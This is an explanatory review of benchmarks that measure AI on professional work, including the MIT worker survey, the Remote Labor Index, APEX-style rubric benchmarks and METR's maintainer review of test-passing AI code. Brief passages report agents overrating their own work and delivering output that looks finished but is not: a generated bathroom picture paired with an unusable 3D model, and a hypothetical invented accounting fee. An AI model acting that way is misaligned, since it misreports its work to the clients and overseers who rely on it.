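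### Throwing out 43% of the data

Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. They removed participants who failed more than one of four attention checks (11.6%), contradicted themselves, rushed through the pages, gave implausible estimates of how long a task takes, or rated all the answers about the same. They also turned away the 13.7% of would-be participants who lacked the required work experience.

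Paid online surveys attract people who click through for the money, so a high rate of exclusions is better than a low one. The rule against repetitive ratings is more debatable, because a worker might honestly think all five answers were fine, or that none were. Removing the first kind of worker lowers the acceptance rate and removing the second raises it, so the net effect is unknown.

About 41% of the remaining ratings came from people who had failed one attention check. Mertens and colleagues analyzed these people separately from those who had failed none. The equations imply acceptance rates between 60% and 61% for both groups at the median task length. The similarity is reassuring about the participants who were kept, but it can't show how the careful people among the excluded 43% would have rated the output.

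Participants mostly self-reported their work experience. The researchers could verify it directly for some participants in some occupations, and they found no meaningful difference between these workers' responses and the others'. Either most people told the truth, or experience has little effect on how someone rates a 700-word answer. The second possibility would weaken the survey's main advantage, which is that its raters know the job.

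The survey covers more tasks as it finds suitable workers on Prolific, and by July 2026 it had covered 57.6% of them. In the March version, Mertens and colleagues warned that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate, in which case the early results would be too favorable to AI. The March sample leaned towards white-collar jobs and somewhat lower-paid occupations, with a median wage of $29 an hour against $33 for the full target.

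### Tasks that GPT-5 wrote

GPT-5 wrote the instances and was also one of the 41 models that answered them. With so many models, any advantage this gave GPT-5 can't have moved the overall rate much. A bigger worry is that GPT-5 may have written requests that suit language models, with every constraint spelled out and every number supplied. The screening for missing information also favors such requests. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, and that the survey excludes these by design.

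The survey's main safeguard is that workers had to confirm that each instance was realistic and representative. Workers did not reject all six instances of any task. But agreeing is easier than objecting, especially for someone who wants to get on with a paid survey, and some of the instances that passed are quite far from the original task. One O\*NET task is "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class". The instance describes a student with dyslexia whose literature essay is due the next day, and it asks for an outline of a 30-minute video call. The acceptance rate for this task therefore measures how well AI plans tutoring, not how well it helps the student, and planning may be the easier part.

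In another instance, a project manager needs a 10-to-12-slide presentation for a customer's executives. The model could only describe the slides in text, while GDPval would have required the slide file itself. GDPval's graders marked models down for cut-off text and broken layouts, which could not occur in the MIT survey.

Mertens and colleagues reply that the word limit rarely constrained the models, since 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words. But the instructions also told the models to be concise and to write fewer than 700 words where possible. A 500-word answer may have been short because of those instructions, and a longer one might have scored higher.

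### How the press read "minimally sufficient"

News coverage in April 2026 focused on the phrase for a score of 7. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (*Fortune*), reported that models "scored a 7" in about 65% of tasks and compared the models to a disenchanted intern. The 65% includes all scores of 7 or higher. In the July data, workers rated about five in six of the accepted answers at least as good as average work, so the comparison understates the quality of most accepted answers.

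Bove also took it as a sign of weakness that the AI's chance of scoring 9 never exceeded 50%, but a 9 stands for superior quality, which most people's work doesn't reach either. He misread the task durations in the study as the time the AI had available, when they are the workers' estimates of how long a person would need.

The opposite error is to read 60% as the share of work that AI can take over, which Mertens warns against in an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school. The models received all the information they needed, which in a real company may be scattered, expensive to bring together or legally off limits. The 60% also excludes the 37% of O\*NET tasks that failed GPT-4's screening, and it counts a task done every hour the same as one done twice a year.

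### Newer data, older models

The survey is still running, and the July version covers its first wave. Lyu and Thompson use a separate extraction from 18 August 2026, with 45,796 ratings and 47 model variants. They set aside 4,501 of these to test AI judges, and workers had accepted 61.1% of the answers in that set. Weighting all tasks or all occupations equally changes this figure by at most half a percentage point.

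The newest models in the July version date from August 2025. GPT-5 is among the best of them, and within a few months GPT-5.2 scored far higher than GPT-5 on GDPval. The models that companies were buying in late 2026 would therefore very likely score higher than 60% on the same tasks.

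## The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the whole project?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement, a browser game or the plans for a new bathroom. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, launched it in October 2025. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The best automation rate at launch was 2.5%. A month earlier, the best model in GDPval had won or tied almost half of its comparisons. By November 2026, the best published automation rate was 41.3%.

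### Buying finished work from freelancers

Scale AI chose freelance work because it clearly shows what AI agents can do on their own. An agent is a model that uses software to work through a job in many steps. A freelancer typically works from a brief and some files, without needing to know much about the client's business. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore consider self-contained requests more realistic in tests of freelance work than in tests of office work.

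For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. On average, these freelancers had completed 89 jobs on the site and earned $23,364. They sold 550 projects for an average of $41 each, a low price because clients had usually paid for the work already. The researchers added a few dozen projects from other sources and removed any that were incomplete or otherwise unsuitable, which left 240. They also replaced real company names and blurred clients' faces. They published ten of the projects and kept the other 230 private so that AI developers couldn't train on them.

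For each project, the researchers kept the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. They also recorded how long the work took and what it cost, relying mostly on the freelancers' memory. The mean time was 28.9 hours and the median was 11.5. The mean price was $633 and the median was $200. A few very large projects, including one that took 450 hours, raise the means.

These averages work out to a little over $20 an hour, so the Index compares AI output with the work of experienced freelancers charging ordinary rates. GDPval's professionals had passed a strict selection process, so the Index's human standard should, if anything, have been easier to match.

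### What the evaluators decide

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's. A special web viewer opens the files, which can be anything from spreadsheets to 3D models. The evaluator then chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
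2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the AI's work is also better overall.

Verdicts 2 and 3 count towards the automation rate. Three people evaluate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep evaluators' personal tastes out of the verdict. In training, evaluators learn to overlook minor flaws and omissions in the AI's work if they are of the kind found in the professional's own work. They judge the work as a whole, because the researchers found that a design could meet every item on a rubric and still look unprofessional.

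None of the three verdicts describes work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still acceptable. In GDPval, this was the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing deliverables. An evaluator for the Index has to give such work verdict 1 or 2, so the automation rate may understate how often a client would accept the AI's work, although few deliverables in 2025 were good enough for this to matter.

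Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the AI's. They are also trained to spot typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images, which helps them find these faults but may make them more suspicious. They spent 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of about 20, while GDPval's graders took over an hour for what were usually smaller tasks. The evaluators could stop at the first flaw that made the work unusable, and some of these flaws are quick to spot, such as a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The time limit will matter more as the work improves and the remaining faults become harder to find. The evaluators' verdicts were nearly unanimous, which is unsurprising because almost all the AI's work failed.

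Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted. To look for wrongly rejected work, two of them reviewed a sample of 50 projects and found none. A sample of that size can't rule out that evaluators wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of the work, which is more than twice the best score at the time, 2.5%. The true rate in October 2025 could therefore have been several points higher than that score, though it was certainly low.

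### Six projects out of 240

The highest score in October 2025 went to Manus, a commercial AI agent, which completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each (2.1%), GPT-5 four (1.7%), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent three (1.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro two (0.8%). With so few successes, the order means very little. Evaluators therefore also compared the agents' deliverables with each other and judged which was closer to being acceptable. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, which suggests some progress that the automation rate was too coarse to show.

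Mazeika and colleagues found four groups of faults in the evaluators' comments from roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable can have more than one fault. The examples come from the paper and from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public table of scores.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that stops far too early |
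| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file, or one in the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Even a client with no design training could reject an empty file or a video missing most of its content. Better tools or a final check might have prevented some of these incomplete deliverables. Poor quality is harder to fix. For example, some of the browser games worked but had graphics that no professional would have delivered.

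Agents succeeded mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos, wrote reports and programmed interactive charts. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook, using the client's recipe photos, the offer text and a coupon code. An image generator can do most of that job in one step, whereas a 3D product animation needs a model, materials, lighting, camera movements and editing that fit together.

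### Better models with better equipment

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The previous best was 4.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some reports give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes in 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The later figure corresponds to 38 successes in all 240 projects, or 15.8%.

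The agents also had much better working conditions than in October.

| | Original set-up | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default for agents operating a desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | Over 30 professional programs |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before delivery | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

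The new software included Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music, and agents could use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much.

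The original conditions probably held the models back. Agents spent only $2.34 per deliverable on average, so the $30 limit was hardly a constraint, but a one-hour limit is short for a project that takes a person several days. Brand and Burnham also note that popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktops the agents used. Some agents relied on a separate video generator, Veo 3, which had trouble producing legible text. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked by typing commands, but only two when it had to use a mouse and screen.

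According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of the projects even though the researchers had already extended the time limit and installed more programs. The later rise must be due more to the critic, the larger budgets and the models themselves than to extra time and software. To separate their effects, someone would have to run an older model such as Opus 4.5 under the July conditions.

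The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models. Both worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, with the same software and a critic. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but most of the gap probably comes from the model, because Fable 5 also costs more to run and the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them.

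A business that wants to match the July results would need this equipment as well as the model. Pasting a brief into an ordinary chat window would probably produce worse work.

### An attractive picture of a bathroom

One of the ten public projects is an apartment redesign. The client supplies an official floor plan, a closer plan of the bathroom, photos and some extra measurements, and wants the following:

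- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic views, a sheet of materials and the 3D model itself
- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches although the original plan is metric
- detailed plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the best layout
- a clean, accurate tracing of the original plan as a technical drawing.

The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on this work. An AI agent has to read a scanned plan, convert the units, keep the toilet where the client wants it, and make sure every drawing shows the same apartment.

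The realistic views are renders, pictures that software calculates from a 3D model. If the model has the right dimensions, the render shows how the finished room would look, and the client can ask for the same room from another angle or with different tiles. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking bathroom picture that came from an image generator, but the 3D model delivered with it had badly formed shapes and no surface textures.

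The picture is therefore useless to the client. It doesn't show whether the toilet fits against the wall, and a contractor couldn't build the room from the accompanying 3D model. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might well have accepted it, because the fault is obvious only in the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety uses this example to explain why its automated judge scored the new AI models far too high.

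Fable 5 did better, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model, but a client still wouldn't have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety reaches the same verdict on two other Fable 5 deliverables. One was an engagement ring that the client wanted redrawn with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. The other was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer models' animation was smoother and better synchronized with the voice-over, but not yet professional.

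The Index doesn't allow revisions, whereas a real client might have sent the ring back with a note about the prongs and accepted the second version. Under the original instructions, agents couldn't ask questions, and each agent delivers its work once. The people who produced the human deliverables had no such restriction, and some of their work may have gone through several rounds of client comments. The automation rate therefore measures how often a client could hand over a brief and use whatever comes back. An agent that gets a project nine tenths right receives no credit, even if a freelancer could finish the job in an hour.

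### Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models

The newest scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released on 9 November 2026. The page lists an automation rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but no score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | original |
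| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | its own |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | more time and software |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | not stated with the score |
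| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | not stated with the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | not stated with the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | not stated with the score |

The November scores need some care because Anthropic published them to promote its own model. It doesn't name the graders beside the scores, and it refers readers to a separate technical document for its methods. The graders were probably from Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, because 230 of the 240 projects are private and the Center for AI Safety described Scale Labs in July as the team that runs the human evaluations. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (43, 50, 51 and 99), which suggests that the graders assessed every project for each model.

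Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, far too many to be chance. New equipment could have contributed, as it did in July. The scoring rule also makes sudden jumps more likely, because every part of a project has to be good enough. Suppose each project had ten parts and an agent got each one right or wrong independently of the others. An agent that got 84% of the parts right would complete about 17% of the projects, and one that got 92% right would complete about 43%. Real projects aren't this regular, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in the parts could more than double the automation rate.

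The same arithmetic applied in October 2025. Agents that completed 2% of the projects may have done much of each project adequately, so their low scores were a poor guide to how much they could help a freelancer.

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) warns against reading 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove. It isn't even the share of freelance work that AI can do, because the figure depends on which projects are in the Index.

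### Whether the mix of projects explains the low scores

The Index contains a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Music composition alone makes up about 6% of it. Brand and Burnham attribute this mix to the rule that evaluators must be able to inspect the output in the web viewer. The Index also leaves out the main writing categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects.

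Mazeika and colleagues argue that the mix of projects is closer to real freelance work than earlier tests, which concentrated on programming, research and writing. They classified Upwork's own categories and found that most belong to none of those three. But this counts every category once, however many jobs it has, and they acknowledge that the jobs themselves lean more towards software than the categories do. Freelancing is also a small and unusual part of the economy, and a project such as animating earbuds is unlike the work of a company's accounts department.

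This mix must have lowered the early scores. Brand and Burnham note that models were generally weaker at work with images and sound than at text. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons in GDPval but completed at most 2.5% of the Index's projects. If a fifth of the Index had consisted of tasks like GDPval's, and GPT-5 had passed 39% of those, as it did in GDPval, its automation rate would have been roughly 9% instead of 1.7%.

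Other differences between the studies matter too. The Index's evaluators knew which work was the AI's, and its projects often require many files that must be consistent with each other. The projects also take people longer, but this is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since the agents did no worse on the Index's longer projects than on its shorter ones.

Results from office work also suggest that the mix of projects is only part of the explanation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI is a research organization, so its work should suit language models much better than jewelry design does. Even with no drawing required, none of the models met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

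## Rubrics written by professionals

Professionals can also write a rubric for a task before any model attempts it. An AI judge or another person later checks each output against the criteria. The experts' work is slow, but they do it only once. In *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues report that their experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. Marking with an AI judge is then very cheap, at about $2 for a full round on the benchmark that Li, Feng and colleagues describe in *JobBench* (2026). The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, requires three human evaluators for every new deliverable.

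The best-known example is the AI Productivity Index (APEX), which Mercor launched in September 2025. Mercor recruits professionals and sells the AI training data they produce.

### A legal memo in 22 criteria

*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm and primary care physician. Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues recruited 76 experts with an average of 7.25 years' experience, some of them from firms such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. Candidates were interviewed and then took a paid test in writing tasks and rubrics. The experts began 300 tasks, and reviewers approved 200 of them, 50 for each job. Each approved task would take a professional between one and eight hours.

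In one legal task from the project, the client is the widowed heir of a musician who released three albums. The model has to write a memo, and its rubric has 22 criteria. The memo must be in the form of a legal memorandum and have no more than 1,500 words. It must state that the musician was an independent contractor. It must also conclude that the albums were not "works made for hire", even though the contract calls them that, and that the copyright in the recordings first belonged to the musician. The rubric gives the word limit and the conclusion about ownership equal weight.

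APEX rubrics have 29 criteria on average. Doctors wrote the longest (36) and bankers the shortest (20). Three AI judges mark each criterion as pass or fail, and the majority decides. The score is the percentage of criteria passed.

No criterion deducts marks for false or irrelevant statements, so a model could score well by including everything that might be relevant. Fennelly and colleagues call this "scattergunning". Answers from Qwen 3 235B averaged about 30,000 characters, eight times the length of GPT-4o's. They were repetitive and sometimes off topic, but the model still came seventh out of 23. Across all the models, however, length explained only 2% of the variation in scores. Other rubric-based tests correct for length directly. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, an answer in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000.

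### APEX scores since September 2025

GPT-5 came first on APEX in September 2025 with 64.2%, followed by Grok 4 with 61.3%. Claude Opus 4.1, which led GDPval in the same month, came twelfth with 55.3%. A difference in grading may partly explain this, since APEX scores are based only on the text of an answer, while GDPval's graders also saw the layout and the finished files.

By November 2026 the best scores were much higher. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index* ranks models separately for each job.

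| Job | GPT-5, September 2025 | Best model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 64.8% | 87.0% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Investment banking | 59.7% | 83.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Law | 70.5% | 79.7% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Medicine | 62.0% | 76.8% (Gemini 4 Neon) |

The table's two columns come from different sets of tasks, as Mercor doubled the number of tasks to 400 in December 2025. *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) describes the new set as more complex and varied, so the table may understate progress. However, Mercor keeps most of the test private but sells more than 50,000 other tasks by the same network of experts. A developer that trains on these could teach its model what such experts like to see in a memo, which would raise its APEX score more than its usefulness to a law firm.

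GPT-5 scored highest on law in APEX, but legal work had the lowest acceptance rate in the MIT worker survey. The two studies used different tasks and models, and they also marked the work differently. In APEX, a legal memo earns a mark for every correct rule it states, even if its conclusion is wrong, whereas a worker who spots the wrong conclusion would probably reject the whole memo.

A model's work also varies more than the scores show. When Fennelly and colleagues gave a model the same task three times, its best and worst scores differed by 11.9 points on average. They used the middle score, but someone at work usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is one of the better ones.

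In January 2026, Mercor added a harder test in which agents have to find the information themselves. Professionals spent five to ten days building a project with realistic files and software for each of the test's 33 "worlds". In *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues report that the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion at the first attempt on 24.0% of tasks (its Pass@1 score). By September 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra in law and 55.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 in banking. That page ranks models by the average share of criteria passed, so comparing its scores with the earlier 24.0% shows little about how much agents have improved.

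The two measures can differ greatly, for the same reason that small faults cause whole projects to fail in the Remote Labor Index. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 29 criteria would average 95% but meet all 29 on only 23% of tasks.

### Weights, chains and severity levels

NVIDIA's ProfBench has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its 38 experts weighted each criterion 4 if critical, 3 if major, 2 if minor and 1 if additional. An answer's score is the share of the total weight it earns. In October 2025, GPT-5 came first with 65.9% overall, and its scores by field ranged from 49.3% in physics to 80.0% in consulting.

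JobBench has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, all of a kind that workers said they would like to hand over. A reporter's task, for instance, is to compare several years of water-quality data with official limits and find the communities most at risk. The criteria are grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and an answer gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. An answer that names the right town after misreading the limit gets no credit for that chain. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May 2026, at 45.9%.

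*OfficeTown* (2026), the newest of these benchmarks, ranks criteria by how much damage missing them would do. Wei, Ying and colleagues simulated 23 organizations staffed by AI models and took 406 tasks from their work. Missing a critical criterion makes the work "essentially invalid or unusable", and missing a major one substantially affects its purpose or usability. The remaining criteria are minor or optional. The four levels have weights of 25, 13, 7 and 3, and related criteria may share a weight. Wei and colleagues also report a Pass@1 score, which requires the work to meet every required criterion.

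The benchmarks also differ in how much of the rubrics professionals wrote. ProfBench's experts wrote all of theirs and were not allowed to use AI. They had to justify each criterion, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Li and colleagues' experts sketched the tasks and the standards to enforce, expanded them with AI help, and later removed weak criteria. In OfficeTown, a language model drafted the rubrics. The 71 experts then reviewed 32,274 draft criteria and recommended changes to 3,842 (about 12%), a much smaller share than ProfBench's reviewers marked. The model may have drafted better criteria than ProfBench's experts did, or OfficeTown's experts may have been less demanding because the drafts looked plausible. Noticing that something is missing from a finished list is also harder than writing the list from one's own experience.

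Li and colleagues also tested their rubrics. They had several agents attempt each task repeatedly, and kept the task only if the attempts together passed more than 90% of its chains. This removes tasks with impossible or badly worded criteria, but it must also remove some legitimate tasks that were too hard for the agents of the time.

### A report with one wrong figure

Suppose a company asks how much cash it will have at the end of March. The correct answer is $140,000, but an AI model's report gives $410,000. The report also lacks a glossary, but it meets the other 18 of the rubric's 20 criteria. A second report gives the right figure but leaves out four optional items: the glossary, a chart, a contents page and a comparison with last year.

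The rubric has two critical criteria, including the cash figure, six major, eight minor and four optional. For the JobBench method, I assume these 20 criteria form five equally weighted chains of four, with the optional criteria making up one chain.

| Scoring rule | Wrong cash figure, no glossary | Right cash figure, no extras |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, as in APEX | 90% | 80% |
| Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, as in ProfBench | 89% | 91% |
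| Weights of 25, 13, 7 and 3, as in OfficeTown | 86% | 94% |
| Chains, as in JobBench | 60% | 80% |
| Any critical failure fails the whole | fail | pass |
| Any failure fails the whole | fail | fail |

With a plain average, the report that could bankrupt the company scores higher than the one it could use. Both sets of weights rank the usable report first, but the dangerous one still scores almost 90%, because the 18 criteria it meets outweigh the crucial one it fails, the cash figure. If the other 19 criteria counted equally, the cash figure would need more than 17 times the weight of each to bring the dangerous report's score below 50%.

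The critical-failure rule leads to the same verdict the client would give. But the result depends entirely on the labels, and if the rubric's author had labeled the cash figure "major", the first report would have passed. The rule also gives a nearly finished report with one wrong number the same result as an empty page, although an accountant who noticed the error could fix it in a minute. Under the strictest rule, a usable report fails because it has no glossary.

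### How the rules rank real models

OfficeTown's results allow the same comparison with real scores. The middle column below is the share of tasks on which a model met every critical criterion. It leaves out a few tasks without a completed evaluation, which count as failures in the other columns.

| Model, October 2026 | Weighted score | No critical failure | All required criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
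| GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.1% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 40.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 58.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 64.2% | 28.0% | 18.5% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score by every rule, but it still missed something critical on one task in five. Whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Terra ranks higher depends on the rule. Assuming passed tasks earned roughly full marks, Terra's failed tasks earned about 60% on average and Opus's about a third. Terra often comes close without finishing, while Opus tends to either finish or fall far short. Someone who plans to complete the drafts herself might therefore prefer Terra, but someone who wants finished work would be better off with Opus.

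The severity levels separate the criteria less than one would expect. Of OfficeTown's 4,836 criteria, 3,156 are critical and 1,582 are major, so only 2% fall in the two lower levels. When two thirds of a rubric is critical, the critical-failure rule is almost as strict as requiring every criterion to be met. Perhaps the selection of criteria removed most of the trivial ones, but reviewers may also have labeled too many critical because overrating a requirement feels safer than dismissing it. A model, rather than an expert, assigned some of the labels.

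### Meeting every criterion and still failing

Mazeika and colleagues compare the Remote Labor Index's holistic verdict to the way academics review papers and grant applications. A holistic verdict is quicker than a long rubric, but they chose it mainly because work, especially design, can meet every item on a rubric and still be unprofessional.

More careful rubric writing would only partly solve this problem. Li and colleagues require every criterion to be objective and precise enough that two graders couldn't reasonably disagree about what they are checking. A client's feeling that a logo looks amateurish can't meet that standard, so it never becomes a criterion. In ProfBench, only 3.0% of the criteria concern style. Having so few style criteria matters less for a chemistry report than for an advertisement, but GDPval's graders often cared about appearance and structure in ordinary office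 documents too.

Good work can also fail a rubric's criteria. One ProfBench task asks for an investment memo on a fund that raises money for vaccines. One criterion requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments, but a banker could write an excellent memo without mentioning this. OfficeTown's experts had instructions to look for valid solutions that a rubric would reject, but nobody can foresee all of them.

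The main argument for rubrics is that other people can check them, repeat the marking and dispute the criteria. Wang and colleagues had two more experts repeat 1,127 of ProfBench's judgements, and agreement was 0.912, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 of their tasks with the rubrics, so a lawyer can point to a criterion they think is wrong, and anyone with the marks can recalculate the scores without it. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators also write down their reasons, but someone who disagrees with an overall verdict can do little except ask for another evaluation.

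A rubric also directs the marker to faults that are easy to overlook. In one OfficeTown task, an agent has to reconcile a company's accounts, with three differences totalling $1,117.50. One of them, $42.50 in card payments, can't be explained yet because the settlement records are missing. The agent should say so and leave the item open. If it invented a plausible fee instead, the workbook might look complete, and an evaluator with ten minutes could easily accept it. A marker whose rubric requires evidence for each explanation would have to check whether any supported the fee.

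Experts can agree on the marking and still disagree about what should be in the rubric. Another chemist may confirm that a report states a certain fact but think the fact unimportant. Fennelly and colleagues found the most disagreement between authors and reviewers in medicine, where good practice also depends on local standards of care. Rubrics seem better when the quality of the work depends on facts and calculations, and holistic verdicts seem better when it depends on the overall impression. Most professional work needs some of both. A rubric could end with the question of whether the work as a whole is fit to use, but none of these four benchmarks includes that question in its score.

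### No score that counts as usable

None of the four benchmarks sets an average score at which work becomes usable. Fennelly and colleagues say that a response with 60% "might be effectively useless", because value often comes in stages. The lawyers they worked with suspect that AI becomes more valuable in live work above certain thresholds, but the paper doesn't specify them. In December 2025, Foody and colleagues wrote that even the best models were "failing to meet the production bar", but gave no number for that bar. Li and colleagues warn against using JobBench to decide whether AI can replace workers or operate without human oversight.

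Pass@1 does set a threshold, but it is a perfect score, which a usable report may well miss. OfficeTown's rules come closest to an acceptance threshold because its experts defined critical failures by whether the work is still usable. But the experts rated the criteria, not the models' outputs, and nobody asked them whether they would use the deliverables that passed. GPT-6 Astra's 74.4% is therefore the share of tasks on which an AI judge found every required criterion met. Lyu and Thompson found that an AI judge can rank outputs well and still misstate how many are acceptable.

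Researchers could find a threshold by asking professionals the MIT survey's question about outputs that already have rubric scores. If professionals would use without edits most of the memos that score above 85% and few of those that score below it, 85% would be a sensible pass mark for memos. The pass mark would probably differ between jobs, and in medicine or law there might not be one unless any output with a critical failure also failed overall.

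## Software: code that passes the tests and code that a maintainer would merge

In software, researchers can easily check whether experts would use work that scores well, because a computer can test code in minutes and an experienced developer can then read it and decide whether to use it. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had developers review AI-written code that had already passed automated tests, and they rejected about 60% of it (METR 2026). They also rejected about a third of the human-written code they reviewed, so the 60% reflects less badly on AI than it would alone.

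### Tests, pull requests and maintainers

A unit test is a short program that runs one part of a larger program and checks the result. If a shop's software has a function that adds 8% sales tax, a test might give it $100 and check that it returns $108. Developers run a project's tests after every change to make sure they haven't broken anything. The tests check only what the code does with the chosen inputs, so messy code passes as easily as clear code.

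The studies here use open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. A user posts an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature. Someone writes the code and submits it as a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges it into the official version or asks for corrections, often several times.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that it doesn't break the rest of the program. The problem counts as solved if all the tests pass, and no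 person reads the code.

### What the maintainers accepted

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and gave them 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they do in real reviews, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. To find out how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

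For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. The approximate AI figures below are calculated from the average gaps METR reports between the models' rates. In these figures, every attempt that failed the tests counts as rejected.

| | Passed the tests | At least 80% of the way to mergeable | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attempts | about 56% | about 32% | about 21% |
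| Human changes | 100% | about 85% | 68% |

The maintainers accepted about 38% of the AI changes that had passed the tests (21 out of 56). METR reports that "roughly half" would not be merged, and The Decoder's headline gives the same figure, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR gets this figure by dividing the AI's acceptance rate of 38% by the human rate of 68%, which gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 56%.

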